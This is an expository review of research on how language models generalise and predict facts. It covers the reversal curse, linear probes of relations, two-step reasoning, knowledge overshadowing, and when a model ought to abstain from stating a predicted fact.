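A model's predictions of arbitrary facts about new subjects can get worse as it memorises more facts about individuals. Before the third phase, the model's probabilities for an unseen person matched the overall frequencies of the answers, which is the best possible prediction without cues. Once it began to memorise individuals, it became overconfident and gave unseen people specific, wrong attributes, though it was still less confident about them than about people it had been trained on.

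### When a regularity meets an exception

Language models get facts wrong when they apply a regularity to a subject that is an exception to it, just as a child who has learned to say "jumped" may say "goed" instead of "went".

Even an ideal predictor makes this mistake. In the registration example, it is wrong about 32% of companies. Most of these errors (28.5 percentage points) are on companies with no region in their names, where a calibrated model would give its answers a probability of only 5%. The other 3.5 points are on companies with a misleading region in their names. The model gives its wrong answers there a probability of 95%, so these errors can't be detected from its confidence.

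*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a controlled experiment that varied the strength of the link between surnames and attributes from 0 to 1, then asked models about people who were not in the training data. When the link was strong, the models tended to give the answer associated with the surname. Methods for detecting hallucinations, including linear probes, became less accurate as the link grew stronger. A likely reason is that these methods look for signs of uncertainty, and models show few when the link is strong.

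The people in that test did not exist, so any attribute the models gave them counted as a hallucination. If they had been real people from the same population, a strong link would have made most of those answers correct. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* gives the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was born in Rome. Inferring his birthplace from his Italian name is reasonable if the model's training text never mentions it, but if the text does, relying on the name ignores better evidence.

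Models sometimes ignore better evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found that models can give false answers even when all their training data is true, because a common pattern overrides a rarer one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) defines this using two groups of statements that share some wording but have different answers. When asked about the rarer group, the model ignores the detail that distinguishes it and gives the more common group's answer.

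Suppose 1,000 training records link companies named after Zhangjiajie to the local registration authority, and one links such a company to Beijing. The model may answer "Zhangjiajie" for that company too, although it was trained on the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that such errors become more frequent as the imbalance between the two patterns grows and as the description of the common pattern gets longer.

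*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) set out to measure how many examples a model needs before it learns an exception to a rule. The researchers used an artificial language of operations on sequences, such as reversing or repeating them, and gave four pairs of operations a new meaning when they occurred together. In the main experiment, each exception occurred 0.1% as often as the rarer operation in its pair. The researchers tracked whether models applied the usual rule to these pairs during training, and when the models memorised the exceptions. Applying the rule at first suggests that a model has learned it, but a good model should eventually get the exceptions right too.

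More training does not correct errors about facts that are missing from the training data, because the model is never trained on the exception. The errors also recur for the same kinds of subject. GPT-4.1-mini mistook a Kenyan with an Indian name for an Indian, and it would probably make the same mistake about many other Kenyans of Indian descent.

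## What must a model already know for a new relation to generalise?

Cues limit how accurate a prediction can be, but they only help a model that can use them. A model might correctly answer that Paris and Munich are both in Europe, yet not connect the two cities when it learns something new about Paris. Mehri and Schütze call a fact *active* if it supports generalisation beyond its own recall, and *inert* if the model can recall it but it does not support such generalisation in a given task.

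The company study did not test whether a model could use companies' types to work out their type codes. Mehri and Schütze ran a similar test, for which they built 70 relations of this kind, with animals as the codes.

### Giving continents animal labels

The construction has four steps:

1. Start with an existing relation, such as the one that links places to continents.
2. Give each continent a random animal as its new label, for example crab for Europe and zebra for Asia. The new relation then links Paris to crab.
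3. Divide the places into two groups. Fine-tune the model on the animals for the first group, without mentioning continents or the rule that connects them to animals.
4. Ask the model for the animals of the second group. If Paris was in the first group and Munich is in the second, the right answer for Munich is crab.

Each continent was assigned an animal at random, and Europe got crab, so the model cannot have read Munich's label anywhere. But under the new relation, two places share an animal exactly when they share a continent. Unless it guesses luckily, the model must group Munich with Paris and not with, say, Osaka to get Munich right. A model that had only memorised the training pairs would score close to chance.

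These models have already learned about the test subjects, unlike a model trained from random weights on company records. Their training data probably included a lot about Munich, and only the animal is new. The experiment therefore mainly tests how well a model can build on what it learned earlier.

A subject's name can still help a model guess the answer, for example when the relation is based on native languages. Mehri and Schütze left out relations whose answer can be read from the subject's spelling, such as a word's first letter, but this does not remove weaker cues such as names.

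They also tried to choose labels that provided no clues to the answers. From 3,048 animal names in WordNet, a database of English words, they kept 179 that are fairly common and easy for all the models to tell apart. For each relation, they then excluded any animal close in meaning to one of its subjects or answers.

Fine-tuning adjusted all of a model's weights. The model processed each training fact 80 times, in 20 passes through four wordings. Afterwards, every model reproduced the trained facts of every relation with 100% accuracy, to the nearest percentage point. Differences in memorisation therefore can't explain why some relations generalise better than others.

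### What a linear probe can read

Mehri and Schütze compared each relation's generalisation with how well a linear probe could read the original answers from the model before fine-tuning. For a place with hidden state h, the probe calculates a score for every continent:

score(continent) = w(continent) · h + b(continent)

The first term is the same kind of weighted sum as in the probe for company finances, but each continent has its own list of weights w. The second term, b, is a constant. The probe's answer is the continent with the highest score.

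A hidden state can contain the answer in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. Suppose the state held two numbers for each company, each either +1 or −1, and the company was based in London if the numbers were equal and in Paris if they differed. Comparing the numbers would always give the right city. But the two kinds of London company, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average to zero, as do the two kinds of Paris company, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any weighted sum therefore gives the two cities' companies the same average score, so the probe cannot separate them. The later layers of a language model can make comparisons like this, so a model may recall a fact that a linear probe cannot read.

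The idea of treating relations as linear formulas comes from work on family trees. Around 2000, Paccanaro and Hinton developed *linear relational embedding*, which represents each person as a list of numbers and each relation as a matrix, a grid of numbers. Multiplying a person's list by the matrix for "father" gives a list close to that of the person's father. Unlike this system, language models were not designed to represent relations this way.

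In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for the same structure in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For each of 47 relations, they took eight example subjects and measured how small changes to a subject's hidden state would change the final hidden state, from which the model produces its answer. They averaged these measurements to get a single linear formula for each relation, then applied it to other subjects. They used only facts that GPT-J answered correctly, and checked how often the formula gave the same first token as the full model.

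| Relation | Linear formula agrees with GPT-J |
|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 92% to 93% |
| Capital of a country | 84% to 87% |
| Sport a professional plays | 78% to 81% |
| Person's occupation | 41% to 46% |
| Company's chief executive | 6% at most |

The ranges in the first four rows come from different wordings of the question, which made little difference. The formula recovered the answers for most subjects in 48% of the relations. It failed most clearly on chief executives. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6% of its answers.

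They noticed that the worst relations tend to have names of people or companies as answers, and suggested that there may be too many such names for a model to encode linearly in a single layer. The relations ranked similarly in other models, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL and 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, so how linear a relation is depends partly on the relation itself.

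A linear formula can also give the right answer when the model does not. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J's top answer was correct for only 2% of these prompts, while the linear formula, applied to the subject's hidden state, such as the one for "England", was correct for 54%.

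The figure of 48% may be too low, because the method can miss linear structure. Valer, Gresele and colleagues compared it with a probe trained to reproduce a model's answer probabilities in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026). This is a stricter test than matching the top answer, and it follows a formal definition of linear relations from *All or None* (2024). The new probe recovered much of the models' behaviour on questions about a sentence's language and tense, where the older method failed. On questions about language, the probe's F1 score against the model's own answers was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B but 0.62 for Gemma 2 2B. Valer and colleagues tested only properties of sentences, so we cannot infer from their results which facts about companies or people are linear.

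### Readability, recall and generalisation

Mehri and Schütze measured three things for each relation and model:

- **Linear readability**, which they call Pre-linearity, is how accurately a linear probe predicts the original answers from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning.
- **Recall** is how accurately the model itself answers the original question before fine-tuning, when it has to choose among the relation's possible answers.
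- **Generalisation** is how accurately the fine-tuned model gives the new labels of held-out subjects.

The probe is also a trained classifier, so it must be tested on subjects it was not trained on. Mehri and Schütze therefore used *cross-validation*. They split the fine-tuning subjects into several parts, trained a probe on all but one part, and used it to predict the answers for the remaining part. They repeated this for each part, so every subject received one prediction from a probe not trained on it.

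The researchers also had to choose which layer of the model to read from, because the same relation can be easy to read in one layer and not in another. In GPT-J, for example, the linear formula for a person's sport worked well from layer 7 to layer 17 and then became much worse. Reporting the best score from all layers would exaggerate readability, since some layers do well by luck. So the researchers split each probe's training subjects again and used only this inner split to choose the layer.

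None of this used the subjects held out for the generalisation test. Readability and generalisation are therefore measured on different subjects, so a few unusually easy subjects cannot raise both.

### Eleven models and 70 relations

Of the 70 relations, 53 came from the BEAR benchmark and 11 from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. One of those 11 relations links companies to their headquarters city, as in British Railways Board → London. Mehri and Schütze show the scores of individual relations in charts without printed values, and their main results concern the pattern across all 70.

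They made the other six relations themselves, using up to 300 towns from 20 regions of the world. Four of these each divide towns into five bands of similar size, by latitude, longitude, elevation or population. The Swedish town of Kiruna, for example, is in the lowest population band, which runs from 150 to 39,653 inhabitants. A band is far easier to get right than the exact longitudes in the company study, since one longitude band stretches from 52.9° west to 16.6° east. Few texts state a town's band directly, so a model's general sense of the town's location and size should matter more than memorised sentences.

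The researchers fine-tuned each of the eleven models separately on every relation, which gave 770 fine-tuned models. For each original model, they then calculated the correlation between readability and generalisation across the relations.

Across models, the correlation between a relation's readability and its generalisation was between 0.87 and 0.92, with an average of 0.89. At that average, differences in readability account for about 79% of the variation in generalisation between relations (0.89²). The correlation was 0.92 for the smallest model, MiniCPM5-2B, and 0.90 for the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, so it did not depend much on size in this range. It was also similar for Qwen3.5-9B before (0.87) and after (0.90) the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

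We can use the correlation to predict which relations will generalise better than others, but it does not measure how accurate the models were. The correlation would be 1 even if generalisation were always half of readability. A larger model may still generalise better on all of the relations.

### Other explanations for the correlation

Some other property of a relation could make it both easier to read and easier to generalise. Candidates include the number of possible answers, which determines the accuracy of uniform random guessing, and frequency in the training text. Other researchers have used the quality of linear representations to estimate how often terms occurred in a model's training text, which suggests that models represent frequent subjects more linearly.

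Mehri and Schütze checked four such properties using *partial correlations*. They used regression to predict both readability and generalisation from each property, then correlated what the regressions left unexplained.

| Property held constant | Lowest of the 11 models | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Number of answers | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
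| Number of fine-tuning subjects | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Frequency of the subjects | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| All four | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The four properties together explain some of the correlation but leave most of it unexplained. Every 95% confidence interval in the last row is above 0.56.

The frequency control is rather crude. It counts how often a subject's name occurs in Dolma, an open text collection used in place of each model's actual training data. A count for "Paris" includes people called Paris and the town in Texas. The count also doesn't show how often the subject appeared with its answer, which may matter more for how a model represents the relation.

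Recall predicted generalisation less well than readability did. Its correlation with generalisation was between 0.63 and 0.74, depending on the model, and fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 when readability was held constant. So recall seems to predict generalisation partly because models tend to have linear representations of the facts they recall well. The remaining correlation is considerable, but it was less reliable when the researchers used ranks instead of raw scores, as the interval then excluded zero for only eight of the eleven models.

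The comparison may somewhat understate the influence of recall, because the researchers tested the original facts with only one template per relation, and wording can greatly change accuracy. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), accuracy on the same capitals was 98.3% in the trained wording but 0.2% in a list format. If one template underestimates what a model can recall for some relations, the measure of recall is noisy, and controlling for it removes too little of recall's true influence.

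The choice of labels hardly mattered. On MiniCPM5-2B, the researchers repeated the whole experiment with 13 other kinds of words, including artefacts, events and substances. The correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, and relations that generalised well with animals also did so with the other labels. Three runs with new random assignments of animals to answers gave correlations of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92.

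### Errors on individual subjects

These correlations compare whole relations. Mehri and Schütze also checked whether a fine-tuned model and the probe tend to make the same individual mistakes. Each wrong animal corresponds to a wrong answer in the original relation. For example, a model that gives zebra for Munich has in effect placed Munich in Asia.

Of the 770 fine-tuned models, 13 made no errors on held-out subjects. The other 757 made 37,571 errors. For each error, the researchers checked whether the wrong answer was among the probe's top three answers for that subject or the original model's top three. They also checked other possible sources, such as the most common answer in the fine-tuning data and the answers of the five most similar subjects. When an error matched several sources, the researchers divided the credit equally among them.

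Some matches are coincidences, particularly if a model overuses one label. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled each fine-tuned model's wrong answers among the cases it got wrong. This preserves how often each label appears but removes any link between labels and particular subjects.

| Possible source of the wrong answer | Share of errors | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's top three answers | 21.5% | 8.8% |
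| Original model's top three answers | 11.5% | 7.3% |

The fine-tuned model's mistakes match the probe's answers at a rate 12.7 percentage points above the shuffled figure, compared with 4.2 points for the original model's own answers. So when a fine-tuned model gets Munich's continent wrong, it is more likely to give the probe's wrong answer than the original model's. This is evidence that fine-tuning builds on the same structure that the probe reads.

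The effect is modest, however, because nearly four-fifths of the credit for the errors went to other sources or to none. The most common answer received only 5.0%, compared with 1.9% for a random wrong label, so falling back on it was not a major cause of errors.

Some of the agreement between the probe and the fine-tuned models may also come from training on the same subjects. For this analysis, the researchers trained the probe on all the fine-tuning subjects. If those subjects included mostly coastal towns in one region, for instance, both the probe and the models could make the same mistake about an inland town.

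### Does linear structure cause generalisation?

The evidence is correlational, since Mehri and Schütze did not change how linear a relation was and measure the effect. We would also expect a high correlation whatever the cause. A linear probe ignores what the answers are called, so replacing "Europe" with "crab" in its training data would not change how it groups the subjects. Measuring readability therefore amounts to training a small classifier to group the same subjects in the same way that the language model will later learn to through fine-tuning. Anything that makes this grouping easy to learn from examples should help both the probe and the language model.

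Recall has no such advantage, because the original model answers without being given any examples of the relation. Buckmann and colleagues' comparison of probes with written answers about company finances had the same imbalance. A fairer comparison would be with a nonlinear classifier trained on the same hidden states and subjects. If it predicted generalisation as well as the linear probe, it would matter whether a classifier can learn the grouping from the hidden states, but not whether that classifier is linear.

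A more direct test could borrow a technique from Hernandez and colleagues, who used their linear formula in reverse to calculate how to change a subject's hidden state so that GPT-J would give a different answer. After one such change, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Across relations, the success of these changes correlated at 0.84 with how well the formula matched the model's normal answers, so GPT-J seems to use the linear structure when it recalls facts. One could make a similar change to a model fine-tuned on animals, by moving Munich's hidden state in the direction the original model associates with Asia. If the answer changed from crab to zebra, the fine-tuned model would be using the same structure for the new relation.

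The relabelled relations are also cleaner than most real ones, because every place in Europe has the label crab, without exception.

Mehri and Schütze trained and scored models on only the first token of each label. This makes little difference for animals, since they chose names with different first tokens, but it matters for ordinary answers. In one relation they had to call New Guinea "Papua" because "New Guinea" and "New Zealand" begin with the same token. For a longitude or a person's full name, a model could get the first token right and the rest of the answer wrong.

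Their selection criteria exclude the least predictable facts. They required each relation to have at least five different answers and dropped any answer shared by fewer than five subjects. Registration numbers are unique, so they could never qualify. Chief executives would fail too, because hardly anyone runs five companies, so this experiment cannot test the kind of relation that Hernandez and colleagues found least linear. When subjects don't share answers, a new relation has no grouping to reuse, and the highest achievable accuracy is close to chance however the model represents its facts.

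For relations with shared answers, the findings suggest training a probe as a quick check before fine-tuning. Suppose a bank has sorted 500 of its suppliers into six risk groups and wants a model to sort the rest. Because a probe does not depend on the groups' names, the bank could train one directly on the 500 labels without knowing which older relation the groups resemble. If the probe did little better than chance on suppliers left out of its training, fine-tuning would probably teach the model to do little more than reproduce the 500 labels. If the probe did well, fine-tuning would be more promising, but the bank would still have to test the fine-tuned model's accuracy on held-out suppliers.

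## Do facts that follow logically from trained facts fare better?

Entailed facts are often not the easiest for models to generalise to, at least when the models have to answer directly, without first writing out their reasoning. This is so even though an entailed fact, unlike a prediction about registered capital or native language, must be true if its premises are. How well models do depends on the type of inference.

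### Six rules in an artificial world

In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) trained BERT from scratch on invented facts, so it could not have read the test answers anywhere. They made a separate set of facts for each of six rules. For symmetry, they trained BERT on hundreds of facts per relation in both directions and on the remaining facts in one direction only, then tested it on the other direction. The training data used artificial names, which the table replaces with ordinary words.

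| Rule | Trained fact | Held-out fact | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack is married to Michelle | Michelle is married to Barack | 98.4% |
| Equivalence | Birds can fly | Birds are able to fly | 98.3% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer | Soccer thrills John | 87.2% |
| Implication | Dogs are mammals | Dogs have hair | 80.5% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big | Jupiter is not small | 20.5% |
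| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep, and sheep are faster than snails | Leopards are faster than snails | 0.01% |

BERT reproduced almost all of its training facts under every rule, so failure to memorise them does not explain the low scores. Composition is the only rule that needs two premises, and BERT almost never applied it to a new case. Negation was hard mainly because BERT had to sort 1,000 attributes, such as "big", into pairs of opposites. With 125 attributes, each pair came up more often, and the score rose to 91%.

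The high scores for symmetry and inversion are misleading. Half of the relations in the symmetry data did not follow the rule, but BERT reversed nearly 100% of the facts about those relations too. Nothing in the training data showed that this was wrong, so Kassner and colleagues added relations that clearly ran one way. Like "is a parent of", such a relation might link Ann to Bob and Bob to Carol, but never Bob to Ann. BERT correctly treated only 14.85% of the held-out facts with these relations as non-symmetric. After a similar change to the inversion data, the inversion score fell from 87% to 17%.

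BERT seems to have learned that the two names in a fact can swap places, without learning which relations allow this. A test of only valid conclusions can't detect the problem, because a model that reverses everything gets all the symmetric facts right.

Kassner and colleagues also tested models trained on ordinary text. The models' answers about which countries share a border were consistent in 152 cases and inconsistent in two, but many of those facts probably appeared in both directions in the training text. Few texts list which planets are smaller than others. The models' answers about size were consistent in nine cases and inconsistent in 36, and included both that the sun is bigger than the Earth and that the Earth is bigger than the sun.

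### The reversal curse

Models that predict text from left to right can fail completely on reversed facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 different phrasings, always with the name and description in the same order.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
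|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

After training on facts that always put a person's name before their description, GPT-3 was no more likely to give the right name than a random one when asked who fit the description. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts stated in both orders made no difference.

Real facts show a similar but smaller gap. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the parent and asked for the child, it was right at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. This comparison is less controlled, because the test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the other direction, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its training text named the parent first. Berglund and colleagues suspect that this order was rarer. *Distilling Directional Verification*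 (2026) reports that models still struggle to name a child when given the parent.

Two differences may explain why BERT reversed facts so readily when GPT-3 could not. BERT trained on far more examples of each rule, and it learns by filling in blanks anywhere in a sentence, so it is trained to predict the first name from the second as well as the reverse. GPT-3 only predicts what comes next. The training method clearly matters, since *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which also learns by filling in blanks, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that it also helped a great deal to train models on each text a second time with the word order reversed but names left intact.

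Neither remedy necessarily teaches a model to reason from a fact to its reverse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that reversal works only if training makes the model predict the name that the reversed question asks for. Their measurements suggest that the model then stores the two directions as separate entries. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that reversal failures also persist in diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked words in any order.

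Weaker evidence comes from a reading test in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026), which gave five small open models a sentence and asked for the relation between two people in it. The models often chose the opposite label, such as "father" for "child". But for a sentence about Niels Bohr and his son Aage, the relation from Aage to Niels is "child" in the answer key and "father" under the definition in some of the prompts. When the prompt had no definitions, two of the models scored below 3% in both directions on one dataset, far worse than guessing among three options, so they may have understood the sentences and read the labels the other way round.

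### Does a derived fact take up extra room?

Lu and colleagues studied the same question in terms of memory capacity. If a model can use a stored fact in both directions, learning the reverse should use little extra capacity.

A model with 41 million parameters was trained on companies' legal representatives, credit numbers and registration numbers. The forward facts gave the number or person for a company, and the reversed facts gave the company for a number or person. Training on both directions together cut the memorisation rate to less than half the rate for one direction, so the model memorised fewer facts in total despite having twice as many to learn. The result was about the same when the reversed facts concerned different companies, so learning the forward version of a fact did not help the model learn the reversed version.

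Lu and colleagues then combined the longitudes of individual companies with the differences in longitude between pairs of them, and did the same with founding dates. A model that has stored two longitudes needs only to subtract one from the other to get the difference. But the differences took up as much of the model's capacity as differences between companies whose longitudes were not in the training data.

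The training data in these experiments included the derived facts, so the results show how models store facts, not whether they can answer questions about held-out ones. Even after 1,000 passes through the data, a small model had not replaced stored answers with a simple calculation.

### Two-step facts and comparisons

"Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. To give that year directly, a model has to identify Michelle, the *bridge* between the two facts, without writing her name, and then recall her birth year.

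In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on random facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data contained every single-step fact, plus many two-step facts built from 95% of them. The remaining 5% appeared only as single-step facts.

After 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of its training facts but got at most 9.2% of the unseen two-step facts right, even though it had been trained on other combinations of the same single facts. Its accuracy on these unseen facts approached 100% only after about 50 times as much training. For two-step facts built from the remaining 5% of single facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

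Wang and colleagues traced this failure to where the model stores facts. The model looks up the bridge in its lower layers and the final answer in its upper layers. The upper layers need their own copy of the second fact, and training creates that copy only for facts that served as a second step in the training data. A fact that the model has seen only on its own is stored only in the lower layers, so the model can't use it for the second step.

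The model also needed very long training to learn comparisons, but it then succeeded even with facts it had seen only on their own. To say which of two people is older, it can look up both ages at once in its lower layers and compare them in its upper layers, so it doesn't need a second copy of either fact.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that their model could answer two-step questions when only the first fact was new to such questions, but failed whenever the second was. They then built a looped version that sends its results through the same layers a second time, so the facts stored there are available for both steps. This version did well on every combination of new and familiar facts.

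*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a reason for caution about this remedy. Most such experiments train a model to predict only the answer, whereas language models train on every token. Zhang and Chen trained on every token and tested two-step questions with a bridge that no two-step training example had used. A standard transformer and two existing looped designs answered almost none of them. Two versions of Zhang and Chen's own looped design were almost perfect when trained only on answers, but when trained on every token, their accuracy rose and then fell. Another option is to change the data. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) wrote single facts in a format that put them in the position where the model handles second steps, and the model could then combine facts it had seen only singly.

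### New facts in pretrained models

Pretrained models do better, probably because they learned to combine facts while training on ordinary text. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on sentences like "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The models then ranked "Japanese" higher as the language spoken in John Doe's city. They also improved when the new fact was the second step of the inference. For instance, after training on the name of Tokyo's mayor, a model could name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

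In the model that Feng and colleagues studied most closely, fine-tuning stored new facts in both early and late layers. The early layers mattered when the new fact was the first step in the reasoning, and the late layers when it was the second. When the researchers continued training a model on facts and their consequences, it failed to generalise if all the consequences came before the facts. This fits their explanation that a model learns to combine facts by training on consequences of facts it has already learned.

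These results may sound more impressive than they are, because Feng and colleagues measured the average rank of the right answer in a list of options, which can improve a lot without the answer reaching first place. They also found generalisation only at some learning rates (how much each training step changes the weights).

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), fine-tuned models answered 81% to 89% of two-step questions correctly when the new fact was the last step, because the answer was what they had just learned to say. When the new fact came first and a known fact had to follow, accuracy was only about 30%. The test changed facts that the models already knew, so the old answers may sometimes have interfered. In one model's test set, the new fact came last in 241 of the 300 cases, so an average over all of them would largely hide the low accuracy on the harder type.

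The small transformers trained from scratch had the opposite difficulty and struggled with new facts in the second step. Feng and colleagues observed that new facts are stored in late layers, which may explain why pretrained models can handle new facts in that step.

### Putting the facts in the prompt

Models are much better at these inferences when the facts are in the prompt. GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement it has just read. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning a model on a set of new facts with putting all or a large part of the set in the prompt. They mainly used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

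The model answered nearly all the reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but almost none after it was fine-tuned on them. The test offered four names, so random guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always chose names it had been trained to give as answers.

The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller for other inferences. Lampinen and colleagues wrote short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with nonsense ones. From "gruds are abmes" (dogs are mammals) and "abmes are rony" (mammals are warm-blooded), a model should conclude that gruds are rony. Models still did better with the articles in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them, but neither method did well on categories for which the articles stated only the larger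 group they belonged to.

Lampinen and colleagues closed much of the gap by having a model draw inferences from facts in its prompt and adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data. This often gave better results than only putting the facts in the prompt. But the inferences are drawn before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model is partly remembering conclusions.

Even when the relevant facts are in the prompt, models cannot always directly answer a question about what follows from them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters and gave them three people's birth years, including Ann's, and three statements like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". When asked for Bob's birth year, none reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The best reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text were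 added. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) reports much better results for 11 open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The larger ones reliably worked out unstated relationships, such as family ties and age order, from two statements, even with invented names. Size and training probably explain much of the difference. Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models were trained on about a fifteenth as much text as Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to one of the model families in the other study.

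### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer a two-step question. Once a model has written "Barack's wife is Michelle", the second step is an ordinary question about Michelle, and the model no longer needs a second copy of the fact about her in its upper layers.

Failures on reversed facts are harder to fix this way. A model that can't get from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Tom Cruise has no obvious first step to write down. It could list famous actors and recall each one's mother, which uses the direction it knows, but this only works if Tom Cruise is on the list. *Distilling Directional Verification* gives some evidence that this could work, because models that fail to name a parent's child can still recognise the relation from child to parent.

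Writing out steps also introduces errors. In a harder comparison task from 2024, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro thousands of facts in the prompt. Its accuracy was 28.7% when it answered directly and 11.3% when it reasoned first, mostly because it concluded that the answer could not be determined. A small transformer trained on the facts for a very long time scored 99.3%.

Newer models make a similar mistake on long deductions. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight leading models on whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Accuracy fell towards chance beyond ten steps. The models increasingly said that the statement could not be proved, often claiming that a fact was missing when it had been given.

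### Certain facts and likely facts

In the company records, a model sometimes inferred a firm's exact longitude from a city in its name, although the name only makes that location likely. But learning two firms' longitudes did not help a similar model store the difference between them, even though that difference follows with certainty from the two values.

Many training examples often support a likely fact. For instance, every record of a firm in Zhangjiajie makes a similar longitude more probable for the next firm there, and the test question has the same form as the training examples. A fact that follows logically from trained facts may depend on just one or two of them, which the model has to recall in reverse or combine in the right layers.

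Another of Kassner and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They sorted entities into groups of ten so that, for example, every plane was faster than every car and every car was faster than every bike. The score for composition rose from almost zero to as much as 76%. They concluded that BERT can learn two-step rules when the data has enough structure. But 90% of the conclusions were in the training data, so BERT had usually learned that a given plane was faster than nine of the ten bikes. It could then guess the same about the tenth bike, which belonged to the same group, without using the facts about cars.

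Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals when other facts pointed to the same answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings can reasonably guess that "eagles are a type of bird", even if it can't reverse "birds include eagles". The categories with only one trained fact had little such support and remained hard, although every tested conclusion followed logically.

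Language models can also fail to make inferences that are likely but not certain. Mehri and Schütze cite a 2024 survey by Chang and Bergen, which found that early models could not reliably infer that robins can fly from the fact that a robin is a bird. Most birds fly, but a model still has to connect robins with the other birds it has learned about.

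## When should a model state a fact it has only predicted?

Lu and colleagues suggest that a model could rely on fact prediction only for types of fact that are highly predictable. They also suggest that when a model can't predict the exact answer, it could give the part it can predict, such as a range. For registered capital, their example ranges are ¥10,000 to ¥100,000 for a fruit shop and ¥10 million to ¥1 billion for an investment company.

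Those ranges contain the true capital of all four unseen companies in their examples, including the two where the model's single figure was wrong by a factor of ten. However, Lu and colleagues may have chosen the ranges with these examples in mind. They also did not test either suggestion, so their paper doesn't show how many correct or false answers the suggestions would add.

### When a guess is worth making

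Whether to state a prediction depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that combines the two. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the examiner chooses in advance. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

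p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The best policy is therefore to answer when confidence exceeds the threshold and to abstain otherwise. A threshold of 50% makes a wrong answer cost 1 point, 75% makes it cost 3, and 90% makes it cost 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

The table applies the rule to BERT's confident predictions of facts missing from Wikidata, using the accuracies that human annotators measured.

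| Relation | Accuracy | Score per answer, t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 82% | +0.64 | +0.28 | −0.80 |
| Developer | 62% | +0.24 | −0.52 | −2.80 |
| Manufacturer | 22% | −0.56 | −2.12 | −6.80 |

At a threshold of 75%, a model should state the native languages it predicts but abstain on developers and manufacturers. At 90%, it should abstain on native languages too. Which relations are predictable enough therefore depends on how bad an error would be, which Lu and colleagues do not discuss.

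The result for native languages at the 75% threshold is also uncertain, because the true accuracy could be as low as 69%, which would give a score of −0.24.

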